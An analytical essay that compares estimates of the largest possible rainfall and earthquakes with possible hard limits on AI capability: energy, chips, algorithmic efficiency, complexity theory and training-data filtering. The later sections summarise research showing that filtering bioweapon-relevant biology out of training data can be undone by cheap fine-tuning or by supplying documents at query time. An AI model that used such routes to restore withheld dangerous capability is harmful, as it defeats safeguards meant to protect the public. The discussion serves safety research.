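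## Whether a maximum exists and whether data can reveal it

Even if every estimate in the previous section was too low, a maximum could still exist. People on both sides have tended to treat three questions as one: whether there is a largest possible storm or earthquake, whether anyone can estimate its size, and whether designers should use that estimate even if it can be made.

### Arguments that a limit exists

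In a 1927 letter that the National Academies quote, Robert Horton claimed that sound meteorological reasoning was enough to show that a limit exists, without any statistics. He had begun working on a theory in 1919, starting with the speed and width of a storm's updraft and the vapour it carries. He later added downdrafts, the sorting of raindrops by size, and the rotation of hailstorms. He never completed the theory, and much of this work was still unpublished when he died in 1945. Few researchers have taken it up since, and nobody yet knows how fast an updraft can go.

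Gilman made a more abstract argument in his 1964 handbook chapter, which the National Academies reprint in part. We can certainly name some depth that rainfall cannot exceed. Any quantity with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and Gilman identified the least upper bound for rainfall with the probable maximum precipitation (PMP).

The mathematical argument that rainfall has a least upper bound is sound, and the loose bound it needs is easy to supply. All the vapour in the earth's atmosphere would make about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water. If a storm dropped all of it on ten square miles, the rain would be about 500 km deep. No storm can do that in an hour, so the least upper bound must lie between the largest storm on record and 500 km, but that range is too wide to help someone design a spillway.

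The loose bound is much tighter for earthquakes, because known faults are too short to produce a magnitude 10 earthquake. However, this bound applies to the whole planet, not to a particular fault or dam.

The 2024 National Academies committee concluded that no first-principles theory supports the existence of bounds on rainfall or gives their size. Taken literally, the claim about existence is too strong, because the atmosphere holds a finite amount of water. The claim is justified if the committee means bounds low enough to be useful.

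### What the rainfall records show

Horton expected the largest observations to cluster just below the limit as records grew longer. If they had, statisticians could have estimated the limit from those observations.

Some hydrologists saw signs of this in envelope curves, which they draw just above the world's record rainfalls for each duration. The National Academies' 1994 review of the PMP included one:

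R = 16.4 × D^0.48

Here R is the depth in inches and D is the duration in hours. For three days, the curve gives about 3,250 mm. In February 2007, a storm on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 to more than 1,000 mm over durations of three to six days. The curve summarized the records up to 1994 and gave no reason to treat them as a limit.

Statisticians look for a bound by fitting the generalized extreme value distribution to annual maxima. It has a location parameter μ, a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at

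upper bound = μ − σ/ξ

and if ξ is zero or positive it has no end. According to the National Academies, fits to rain gauges around the world often give a ξ of zero or more, and more than 5,000 American flood records point the same way. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis looked for a bound in the materials of the PMP method itself. They analysed historical dew points, and also series of storms that they had scaled up for moisture in the standard way, and found no evidence of an upper limit in either.

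The committee concluded that the evidence points to unbounded distributions with heavy tails, in which very large values are rare but not vanishingly so. This describes the data fairly, but it cannot hold for all values, because an unbounded distribution gives some tiny probability to impossible amounts, such as 500 km of rain in an hour. The fitted values of ξ also vary a good deal between gauges, partly by chance. It is safer to conclude that rainfall shows no sign of nearing a limit within the observed range.

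Vít Klemeš, a Canadian hydrologist, distrusted both the PMP and statistical estimates of rare floods. The National Academies cite his 1993 work among the criticisms that the PMP does not provide the zero risk its definition implies. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* (2000), he argued that fifty years of increasingly elaborate mathematics had not made estimates of rare floods any more valid. Analysts choose a formula, fit it mostly to ordinary floods, and use it to estimate extraordinary ones. If a different kind of storm causes the extraordinary floods, data on ordinary floods may contain little information about them.

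### From "maximum possible" to a list of steps

The Weather Bureau was uneasy early on about its term "maximum possible precipitation". In 1947 it defined this as the depth that rain can reach but not exceed under known meteorological circumstances. In the same passage, which the National Academies reproduce, it called its values estimates with a "range of tolerance" because nobody fully knew the laws that limit rainfall.

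A 1956 report introduced the name "probable maximum precipitation" as a synonym for "maximum possible precipitation". The new name reflected uncertainty about the estimates, but the U.S. Weather Bureau left the values unchanged and gave designers no margin to cover that uncertainty. In 1960 the Bureau still wrote that there was "no doubt" that a physical upper limit existed. Someone who thinks the true maximum may well be higher than the estimate has a reason to build for more than the estimate.

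In 1973 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) added an operational definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as the steps hydrometeorologists follow to estimate it. The WMO argued that, whatever the philosophical objections, competent meteorologists and engineers had examined the answers and judged them good enough for design. Using the same steps across a region would also make dams there more uniform in safety and cost. In 1986 it added that the values had "virtually no risk of being exceeded", a statement about probability without a number.

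If the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is defined as whatever a fixed procedure produces, no storm can show that it was wrong, although the procedure does make estimates uniform and give regulators something to check. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) did not quite accept this consequence, since its 1973 manual also called any estimate that a storm later exceeded too low, which implies a maximum separate from the estimate. The National Academies add that this definition makes a statistical margin of error impossible, because the procedure no longer estimates anything separate from its own result.

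The 1994 review said that having two definitions of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) had confused people and held back better methods. The World Meteorological Organization dropped the operational definition in 2009, but its new manual had three slightly different definitions of the PMP, including one that describes rain of that depth as "likely to happen".

### Why a catalogue rarely reveals its own limit

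Even if a limit exists, a complete and accurate catalogue may contain almost no information about where it is. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) showed this for earthquakes in *Estimation of the Maximum Possible Magnitude in the Framework of a Doubly Truncated Gutenberg–Richter Model*. They assumed that magnitudes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law between a known minimum, m₀, and an unknown maximum, m₁, and asked how well a catalogue determines m₁.

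If the catalogue contains n independent earthquakes, the chance that none of them is larger than x is

P = { [1 − 10^(−b(x − m₀))] / [1 − 10^(−b(m₁ − m₀))] }ⁿ

Let x be the largest magnitude on record. To get a 95 percent upper limit on m₁, an analyst raises m₁ until P falls to 5 percent. If m₁ were any larger, it would be surprising that no event had exceeded x. But as m₁ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and P levels off. If it levels off above 5 percent, the analyst cannot rule out any value of m₁, however large.

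Take 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, with b equal to 1. Without any limit, one of them on average would reach magnitude 7. If the largest is in fact 7.0, P levels off at 37 percent, so the catalogue is entirely compatible with there being no limit. The analyst gets a finite answer only if the largest earthquake is surprisingly small:

| Largest magnitude in the catalogue | 95% upper limit on the maximum |
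|---|---|
| 6.40 | 7.0 |
| 6.50 | 7.8 |
| 6.52 | 8.5 |
| 6.53 or more | None |

Seismologists often disagree by 0.1 or more about the magnitude of a single earthquake, and here a disagreement of that size could change the result from a limit of 7.0 to no limit.

Finite answers are also rare. About 7 percent of catalogues this size would give one if the true maximum were 7.5, and 5 percent would if there were no maximum. A finite answer is therefore hardly evidence that a maximum exists. To be sure of getting one when the true maximum is 7.5, an analyst would need a catalogue of about 9,500 earthquakes, nearly ten times as long as this one.

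Bayesian methods, which update a prior judgment about m₁ with the data, do not solve the problem. The catalogue rules out any maximum below the largest earthquake on record, but above that, smaller values fit the data only modestly better than larger ones. In the example with a largest magnitude of 7.0, a maximum just above 7.0 fits only 2.7 times as well as no maximum. If the analyst initially treats all values of m₁ as equally plausible, the updated probabilities do not add up to a finite total. Capping m₁ at, say, 9 or 10 makes the total finite, but the answer then depends mainly on the cap.

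Holschneider and colleagues recommend estimating the largest earthquake expected in a stated number of years, for which exact confidence intervals exist, instead of the largest possible one. They also suggest that physical models of particular faults might establish a maximum where statistics cannot. This fits with current practice, in which analysts estimate a fault's maximum from its length rather than from a count of its small earthquakes.

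Rainfall has the same difficulty. Consider a gauge with a location parameter of 60 mm and a scale parameter of 20 mm, and let only the shape change:

| Shape ξ | Upper bound | Depth with an AEP of 1 in 10,000 | Depth with an AEP of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 160 mm | 144 mm | 154 mm |
| −0.05 | 460 mm | 208 mm | 260 mm |
| −0.01 | 2,060 mm | 236 mm | 318 mm |
| 0 | None | 244 mm | 336 mm |
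| 0.1 | None | 362 mm | 656 mm |

When ξ is well below zero, the bound is only slightly above the million-year depth, so a designer gains little by using it. As ξ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity while the rare depths hardly change. The National Academies calculated how much data is needed to estimate each quantity with a standard error below 12.5 percent, and found that estimating a bound takes far more data than estimating even a very rare depth.

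This is a good argument for preferring the rare depth, but the rare depth is still hard to estimate. In the table, raising ξ from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles the million-year rainfall, and a few decades of data from one gauge are usually not enough to tell those two values of ξ apart.

### Krinitzsky's defence of the maximum

The strongest opposition to replacing maxima with probabilities came from earthquake engineering. Ellis Krinitzsky, a geologist with the US Army Corps of Engineers, argued against the change in a series of articles that included *Deterministic versus probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for critical structures* (1995). He accepted probabilities for ordinary buildings, where the question is how much protection is worth paying for, but he thought it was unsafe to use them for dams and nuclear plants.

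Krinitzsky objected partly to how probabilistic analysts use data. They often fit a line to many small earthquakes and extend it to the large ones that matter, but he argued that the line is a poor guide to how often a particular fault produces a large earthquake. Where data ran out, they used weighted opinions from panels of experts, and he did not think that averaging guesses turned them into evidence. His more basic point was that the return period is irrelevant to a structure that must not fail. If a fault can produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, the dam has to survive it, whether it comes next year or in 10,000 years.

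Probabilists replied that deterministic analysts also design for less than the worst case. They take the largest earthquake but only its median or 84th-percentile shaking, so that earthquake may well shake the dam harder than they assumed. Bommer (2002) argued in *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment* that the division between the two schools was exaggerated. Both have to choose an earthquake and a level of shaking, and a probabilist can use evidence from trenches and slip rates instead of the fitted line. Experts also disagree about which fault segments can break together. A deterministic analysis picks one answer, so its readers may not know about the disagreement.

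The reply succeeds against the claim that return periods are irrelevant, because that claim requires a design load that nothing can exceed, and the equations for shaking have no such value. Krinitzsky's complaint about expert opinion is harder to dismiss, especially at very small probabilities. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100 million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 500,000, 200 times the estimate of the other four. A single expert with a pessimistic model can therefore determine almost the whole result.

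### Shaking that rock could not carry

At Yucca Mountain, analysts applied the probabilistic method to much smaller probabilities than dam engineers use. Federal rules for the proposed nuclear waste repository required them to consider any event with at least 1 chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. A study completed in 1998, which used panels of experts on faults and ground motion, extended its hazard curves to that probability. There, the curves gave peak accelerations of roughly 10 g and ground velocities of roughly 10 metres a second. Instruments measured about 3 metres a second in the 1999 Taiwan earthquake, which produced some of the fastest ground motion on record.

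This follows from the bell curve for shaking. Suppose that a nearby fault breaks once in 10,000 years. To reach an annual probability of 1 in 100 million, an analyst needs the shaking that only 1 in 10,000 such earthquakes would exceed, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the median. With a σ of 0.6, that is 9 times the median. If disagreement among the experts widens the overall spread to 0.9, it is 28 times the median. Few recordings exist of shaking that far above the median, so the result depends on the shape of a curve that analysts fitted to much more ordinary shaking.

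Rock cannot transmit shaking of any strength. A shear wave puts the rock it passes through under a stress of

τ = ρ × β × v

where ρ is the density of the rock, β the speed of the wave and v the velocity of the ground. With a density of 2,200 kg per cubic metre, a wave speed of 2,000 m a second and a ground velocity of 10 m a second, the stress is 44 million pascals. Porous volcanic rock near the surface, like that at Yucca Mountain, would break well before that, and broken rock cannot pass the wave on at full strength.

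In *Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) simulated earthquakes that released as much stress as the crust could hold, and chose the rupture speed so that waves from all parts of the fault reinforced each other at the site. The largest horizontal velocity they could produce at the depth of the waste store was 3.6 metres a second. The 1998 study's horizontal estimates exceeded this limit for annual probabilities below about 1 in a million, so those estimates were too high. Its vertical estimates stayed below the vertical limit of 5.7 metres a second, even at an annual probability of 1 in 100 million.

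Government analysts also examined the rock itself, which is 12.8 million years old and full of small cavities. They argued that very strong shaking would have cracked it in a way that geologists do not find. This record is far longer than any earthquake catalogue, but it still cannot rule out very rare shaking. If some level of shaking had an annual probability of 1 in a million, it should have happened about 13 times since the rock formed, so the absence of damage is strong evidence that the probability is lower. If the probability were 1 in 100 million, there would be an 88 percent chance that such shaking had not happened yet.

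Dam engineers have also capped their probability curves, with less justification. According to the National Academies, rainfall studies for individual dams since the late 1990s have estimated depths with annual exceedance probabilities of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, and some have used the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as the upper end of the curve. The cap at Yucca Mountain came from the strength of rock and the stress in the crust, whereas a cap at the PMP rests on the judgments about storms that the probabilities were meant to replace.

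### A very small probability in place of a maximum

The 1994 review kept the PMP because no other method was clearly better. In 2024 the National Academies concluded that improvements in weather models and computing had changed this. They kept the name but redefined the PMP as a precipitation depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" for a given place, duration, area and climate period.

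Under the old definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the natural limit was assumed to be fixed. The new definition specifies a climate period because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, so a dam can have one PMP for today's climate and another for the middle of the century.

In 1965, a critic named Alexander proposed definitions of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) that had no upper bound. Australian guidance has assigned probabilities to the PMP since 1987. In 2019, the American Nuclear Society replaced the PMP as a design standard with a probabilistic assessment of flooding.

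The committee did not say how low "extremely low" should be. It expected two dam failures a year at a probability of 1 in 10,000, which suggests that most dams need a smaller one. The annual exceedance probabilities of current values may differ by a factor of a thousand, so dams that formally meet the same standard may carry very different risks. The committee asked federal and state agencies to agree on a figure, and the National Academies allow it to vary with place, duration and area.

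The agencies will have a strong incentive to choose figures that reproduce the depths they already use. The committee worries that large changes caused only by a new method would undermine confidence in it, and suggests guiding the choice by using models to find the AEPs of updated conventional estimates. This would ease the transition, but it would also let the old judgments about where the Smethport storm could occur influence the new standard. Their effect would at least be quantified.

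### Simulating enough years

Rainfall records are too short to supply such small probabilities, so the committee wants to simulate more years of weather. It plans to use climate models that divide the atmosphere into cells 1 to 5 km wide, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms. Researchers would run each model many times over the same period of at least 30 years, with slightly different starting conditions, so that each run produced different weather in the same climate. Because the simulated storms would already be in the right places, researchers would not have to decide by hand which ones could cross the Appalachians.

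Simulating enough years to capture the rarest rainfall takes a great deal of computing. Simulating 10,000 years would take 334 runs of 30 years, which would contain on average one exceedance of the 10,000-year rainfall. The committee therefore expects to count exceedances directly only for probabilities down to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and to fit an extreme value curve for rarer rainfall. It would fit the curve only to rainfall above a high threshold, so that ordinary storms don't distort it. If rain passes the threshold once in ten years, the committee would need ten times as many simulated years to get as many data points as it would from annual maxima.

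More runs reduce the error that comes from having too few storms, but not errors in the model, which every run shares. The National Academies therefore recommend a separate project to test whether models reproduce historical storms for the right physical reasons. They expect improvements to the present method within about six years and the full transition to models in 10 to 15 years. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would lead the work, and is also asked to help digitize the Army Corps of Engineers' storm catalogue and to extend it with radar measurements.

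The method will probably be weakest for small dams. Half of the high-hazard dams in the United States have drainage basins smaller than 20 square kilometres, according to the National Academies. In a model with cells 3 km wide, a basin that size covers about two cells.

Machine-learned weather models may provide many more simulated years with a fraction of the computing, and the committee suggests using them to add runs. But it is doubtful that they can produce storms worse than any they learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the FourCastNet model on weather data from which they had removed the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). These versions forecast everyday weather about as well as the original but could not accurately forecast category 5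 storms, which would have required maximizing the weaker storms they had learned from. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it could transpose what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

Regulators are extending statistics from ordinary rain gauges to rarer storms. National rainfall frequency estimates stop at an annual exceedance probability (AEP) of 1 in 1,000, but nuclear plants need estimates for much rarer rainfall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions*, published in March 2026, describes methods for estimating rainfall in mountainous areas at AEPs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. Much of the work is older, since the Bureau of Reclamation team that did it had already taught the methods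 to the Commission's staff in August 2017.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study used an algorithm to sort rain gauges in the Tennessee River Valley into 14 groups with similar location, height and rainfall, and pooled the records within each group. Like storm transposition, pooling uses data from many places to make up for short records at any one place, but it draws on every gauge's annual maxima instead of a few famous storms. The team then fitted the same type of extreme value distribution with two methods, a quick one based on resampling the data and a Bayesian one. The resampling method consistently gave narrower uncertainty ranges, but the team considers the Bayesian ranges more appropriate. Neither method's ranges cover the possibility that the distribution is the wrong shape, which the study left aside.

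## Which hard limits apply to AI capability

The strength of the rock at Yucca Mountain limited how hard the ground could shake, and this limit was low enough to show that some estimates of the shaking were too high. A comparable argument about AI would need a limit on what a system can do. Most of the candidate limits apply to something the system uses, such as electricity or data, so someone still has to judge how much capability a given amount can produce.

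### Energy and chips

A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt of electricity. In a year, or 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, it supplies

10⁹ × 3.16 × 10⁷ = 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules

How much computation this pays for depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs up to 989.4 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 34 percent of that speed, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, do when they cost their own experiments. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Allowing as much again for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, a gigawatt runs about 714,000 chips, and in a year they perform

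714,000 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3.16 × 10⁷ = 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

or roughly 10²⁸. Newer chips do more with each joule, so a data centre built today would beat this figure.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) used the same estimate and noted that developers often keep the exact amount secret. Larger runs may therefore have gone unreported since. A gigawatt-year of energy would be enough for 15 runs the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would need the whole gigawatt-year about 20 months after Grok 4.

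Thermodynamics sets a much higher ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A gigawatt-year would then pay for about 10³⁶ operations, over 100 million times as many as the H100s could perform.

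Conventional chips would reach other limits long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy that such a chip must lose by switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. They put the ceiling at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. But they had to judge how many transistors an ideal chip would switch for each operation and how much energy reliable switching needs. For transistor switching alone, the limits they consider plausible differ by a factor of more than 3,000. As with rainfall, the calculation starts from a law of physics but soon depends on what the analyst thinks engineers or nature can achieve.

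*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that even Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. For example, if a logic gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, its inputs usually can't be reconstructed from its output. A computer could avoid the limit by using only steps whose inputs can be reconstructed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left such reversible machines out of their estimate because building them would require a fundamental change in chip design.

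None of these limits constrains capability much. *But won't we run out of data*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against building superhuman AI, says a human body runs on about 100 watts. At that rate, a gigawatt would power ten million people. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. That figure is very uncertain, but a gigawatt-year on H100s would supply 7,600 times as many. An energy limit therefore cannot rule out anything a person can learn to do, such as breaking into a computer network, and a safety case usually has to rule out such things. Energy bounds one factor in capability, as moisture does in the rainfall equation P = E × q × w × D.

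### Algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles the effective compute of every installed chip. A limit on energy or chips therefore doesn't limit effective compute unless something also limits efficiency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency gains of two to six times a year. After five years of such gains, a fixed amount of computation would be equivalent to 32 times as much at the low end of this range and about 7,800 times as much at the high end.

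Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the question through test results. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α describes how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. The efficiency gains that they estimated from this scale are higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with them. The method reduces each model to a single number, and they acknowledge that capability is not really one-dimensional. A model can be ahead of its score in programming and behind it in interpreting images.

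*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put a decade's gains at a factor of 22,000, or an average of 2.7 times a year. The 2025 paper estimates about 3,360 for large runs, or 2.3 times a year, and suggests only 20 for very small ones, or 1.3 times a year. At the scale of 2023 training runs, 72 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which most language models now use.

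An average yearly rate is a poor guide if a single change produced most of it. A storm catalogue has the same problem when one storm, such as Smethport, sets the estimate for a whole region. Nobody can tell from the record whether or when another change as large as the transformer will come.

A ceiling on efficiency must exist, because a computer with a fixed memory can run only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must be the best. Like Gilman's argument for a least upper bound on rainfall, this doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Forethought estimates it at about a trillion times present efficiency. It imagines a future model trained with 10²⁹ operations that gets as much from each operation as a brain does. Since a person learns with 10²⁴ operations, this leaves room for a factor of 100,000. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10,000 and 10 billion to account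 for better data and better algorithms than the brain's.

The starting point was an extrapolated figure 200 times larger than the Grok 4 estimate. If a model that learned as much as a person needed only 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the first factor would shrink from 100,000 to 500. Forethought calls the estimate tentative, and the calculation mainly shows how little anyone knows about this ceiling. Efficiency plays the same role here as the updraft in the rainfall equation, whose maximum is also unknown.

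### Knowledge that a model never received

Information theory provides a limit on capability itself. If someone chooses a secret of k random bits and nothing about it reaches the model, the model's chance of guessing it is 2⁻ᵏ, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128 bits. More computation or a better algorithm cannot improve that chance.

People worked out most dangerous knowledge from other facts and wrote it down, so a model trained without it may be able to work it out too, or a user may supply it. Developers can test how much of a subject a model can recover in these ways by leaving that subject out of the training data.

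Keeping a subject out of training data completely is difficult. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoided sorting modern text by training a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) only on text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), they showed the model a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then tested it on Python problems. Users can include Python in a prompt even though the training data contained none.

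In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a more dangerous subject, biology relevant to bioweapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version of the test, in which they never saw the options side by side, and their general abilities did not suffer.

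Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in and training models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computation by a factor of about 30. Token filtering reduced scores on medical licensing questions to about chance.

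These effects are large, and they grew with model size. But slowing learning by a factor of 7,000 does not guarantee that the model cannot learn. Medical performance still improved as the filtered models grew.

How much a model can infer about a subject missing from its training data depends on how closely that subject resembles the rest of the data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, left whole topics out of a collection of children's stories. The remaining stories contained most of what a model needed to handle stories about deadlines, so a model that had never seen one did as well on them as a model trained on the full collection did 65 percent of the way through training.

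### What later training and retrieval restore

Someone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it by training it further on chosen data. The table shows how far fine-tuning restored the performance that filtering had removed. Performance measures differ between the works, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Work | Parameters | Subject left out | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to bioweapons | About 305 million tokens |
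| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Proteins of viruses | 47 to 79 dollars of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens |

O'Brien and colleagues tried at most the 305 million tokens in the first row, and they describe their models as resistant up to that point. Maiwald and colleagues instead treat 305 million tokens as the amount that undoes the filter, and put the cost of such a run at about 50 dollars. On either reading, filtering was far stronger than earlier safeguards added after training, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually removed. Attacking it still took little data, since 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the original training data.

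Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At their largest model size, this raised the fine-tuning needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model by a factor of 20, to 2.09 million tokens, with little damage to other subjects. That much fine-tuning still takes one H100 less than a minute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Even after much longer fine-tuning, though, the model was worse at medical questions than a model with filtering alone, so some of the defence remained.

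Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, which biologists use to design and study proteins. Filtering out viral proteins hurt the larger models most, and recovering the lost ability took more training as model size grew. They suggest that the training needed might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found no such growth for filtering alone. The fine-tuning needed for recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. All these models are tiny by current standards, so it is still unclear whether recovery gets harder with size in the systems that most need a bound.

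Data on other subjects can restore some of the capability lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins, which closed 63 percent of the model's original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and their filtered models did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about online search, which can give a model information its developer withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, because a person could use the search tool directly. That reply is fair when the answer is a single fact, but less convincing when the person could not understand or combine the documents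 without help.

### What complexity theory rules out

Some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems are solvable, but every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These results apply to any AI system that runs on a computer.

Mathematical limits on computation exclude less than one might hope, because they apply to methods that must handle every case of a problem, including the worst. The time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, yet programs beat every human player on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. Similarly, a system that finds flaws in most real software could do great harm even though no system can find every flaw in every program.

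Complexity gives a tighter bound when combined with the energy calculation. An attacker trying every possible 128-bit encryption key may need 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, trials. Even if each trial took a single operation, H100s using a gigawatt-year of energy would test only one in 45 billion of the keys. At Landauer's limit, the full search would still take a few hundred gigawatt-years. A search for a 256-bit key would take about 10⁴¹ gigawatt-years.

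This bound also assumes that there is no faster attack on the ciphers in use, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of trials. More practically, an intruder who wants the data can steal the key or trick an employee into handing it over instead of searching for it. Similarly, the length of a fault limits the size of an earthquake but not the shaking at a dam.

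Other results concern the transformer's design, which passes input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Theorists have proved that a transformer whose internal numbers have limited precision can compute, in one pass, only what a class of fixed-depth circuits called TC⁰ can compute. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, some simple tasks lie outside it, such as tracking where each of five objects ends up after a series of swaps of any length. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, and a long enough series has more steps than the network can fit into its layers.

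The limit loosens when the model writes down intermediate steps. It can note the new arrangement after each swap, read the note and continue, and every token it writes gives it another pass through the layers. Theorists have shown that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This covers most practical computing. A developer could keep the tighter limit by allowing only one pass per answer, but would give up the step-by-step reasoning that current systems rely on. Anyone who could feed the output back in as input could also get around the one-pass limit.

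### Waiting for chips and experiments

Computation takes time as well as energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note that light travels only 16 cm during one tick of an H100's clock, so distant chips cannot share results within a tick. Adding chips speeds up only the work that they can divide among themselves. If a fraction s of a project's time goes on steps that nothing can shorten, the whole project can become at most

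1/s

times as fast. Suppose that a biology project takes 24 months, of which six go on waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that did everything else instantly would finish in six months, four times as fast.

Where s is known, this limit is firm and tight. It limits how soon a result can arrive, which matters to anyone planning a defence, but not what the result can be. The fraction can also change, because a better researcher may need fewer rounds of experiments, run more of them side by side, or find the answer in measurements someone else has published. For work done entirely on computers, such as looking for flaws in software, s may be close to zero.

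Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a one-year run on existing hardware as a soft upper limit on training compute. The limit is economic, because hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a run started later may overtake a very long one. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

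### Limits that developers impose

AI developers can impose limits on a system by choosing how much computation to train with, what data to leave out and who may use the result, whereas a dam designer cannot control the size of a storm. Developers can make these limits as tight as they like, but unlike Landauer's limit or the speed of light, they hold only while somebody maintains them. For example, the fishing club that owned the South Fork dam lowered its crest, which reduced the flood the dam could safely pass.

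A cap on training compute is the easiest imposed limit to state, and found limits help to check it. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days could have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, by the calculation for H100s. For an upper bound, an inspector would assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout, which gives 5.5 × 10²⁶. The inspector needs to know the power supply and the type of chip, but doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims for the rest.

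Without such access, outsiders have to guess how much compute a developer used. When Epoch AI listed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, some developers had disclosed so little that it estimated their training compute from their models' benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a survey, but it would be circular to use such an estimate to argue that a model cannot do much because it was trained with little compute. The inference would fail in the most dangerous case, a model that gained unusual ability from little compute.

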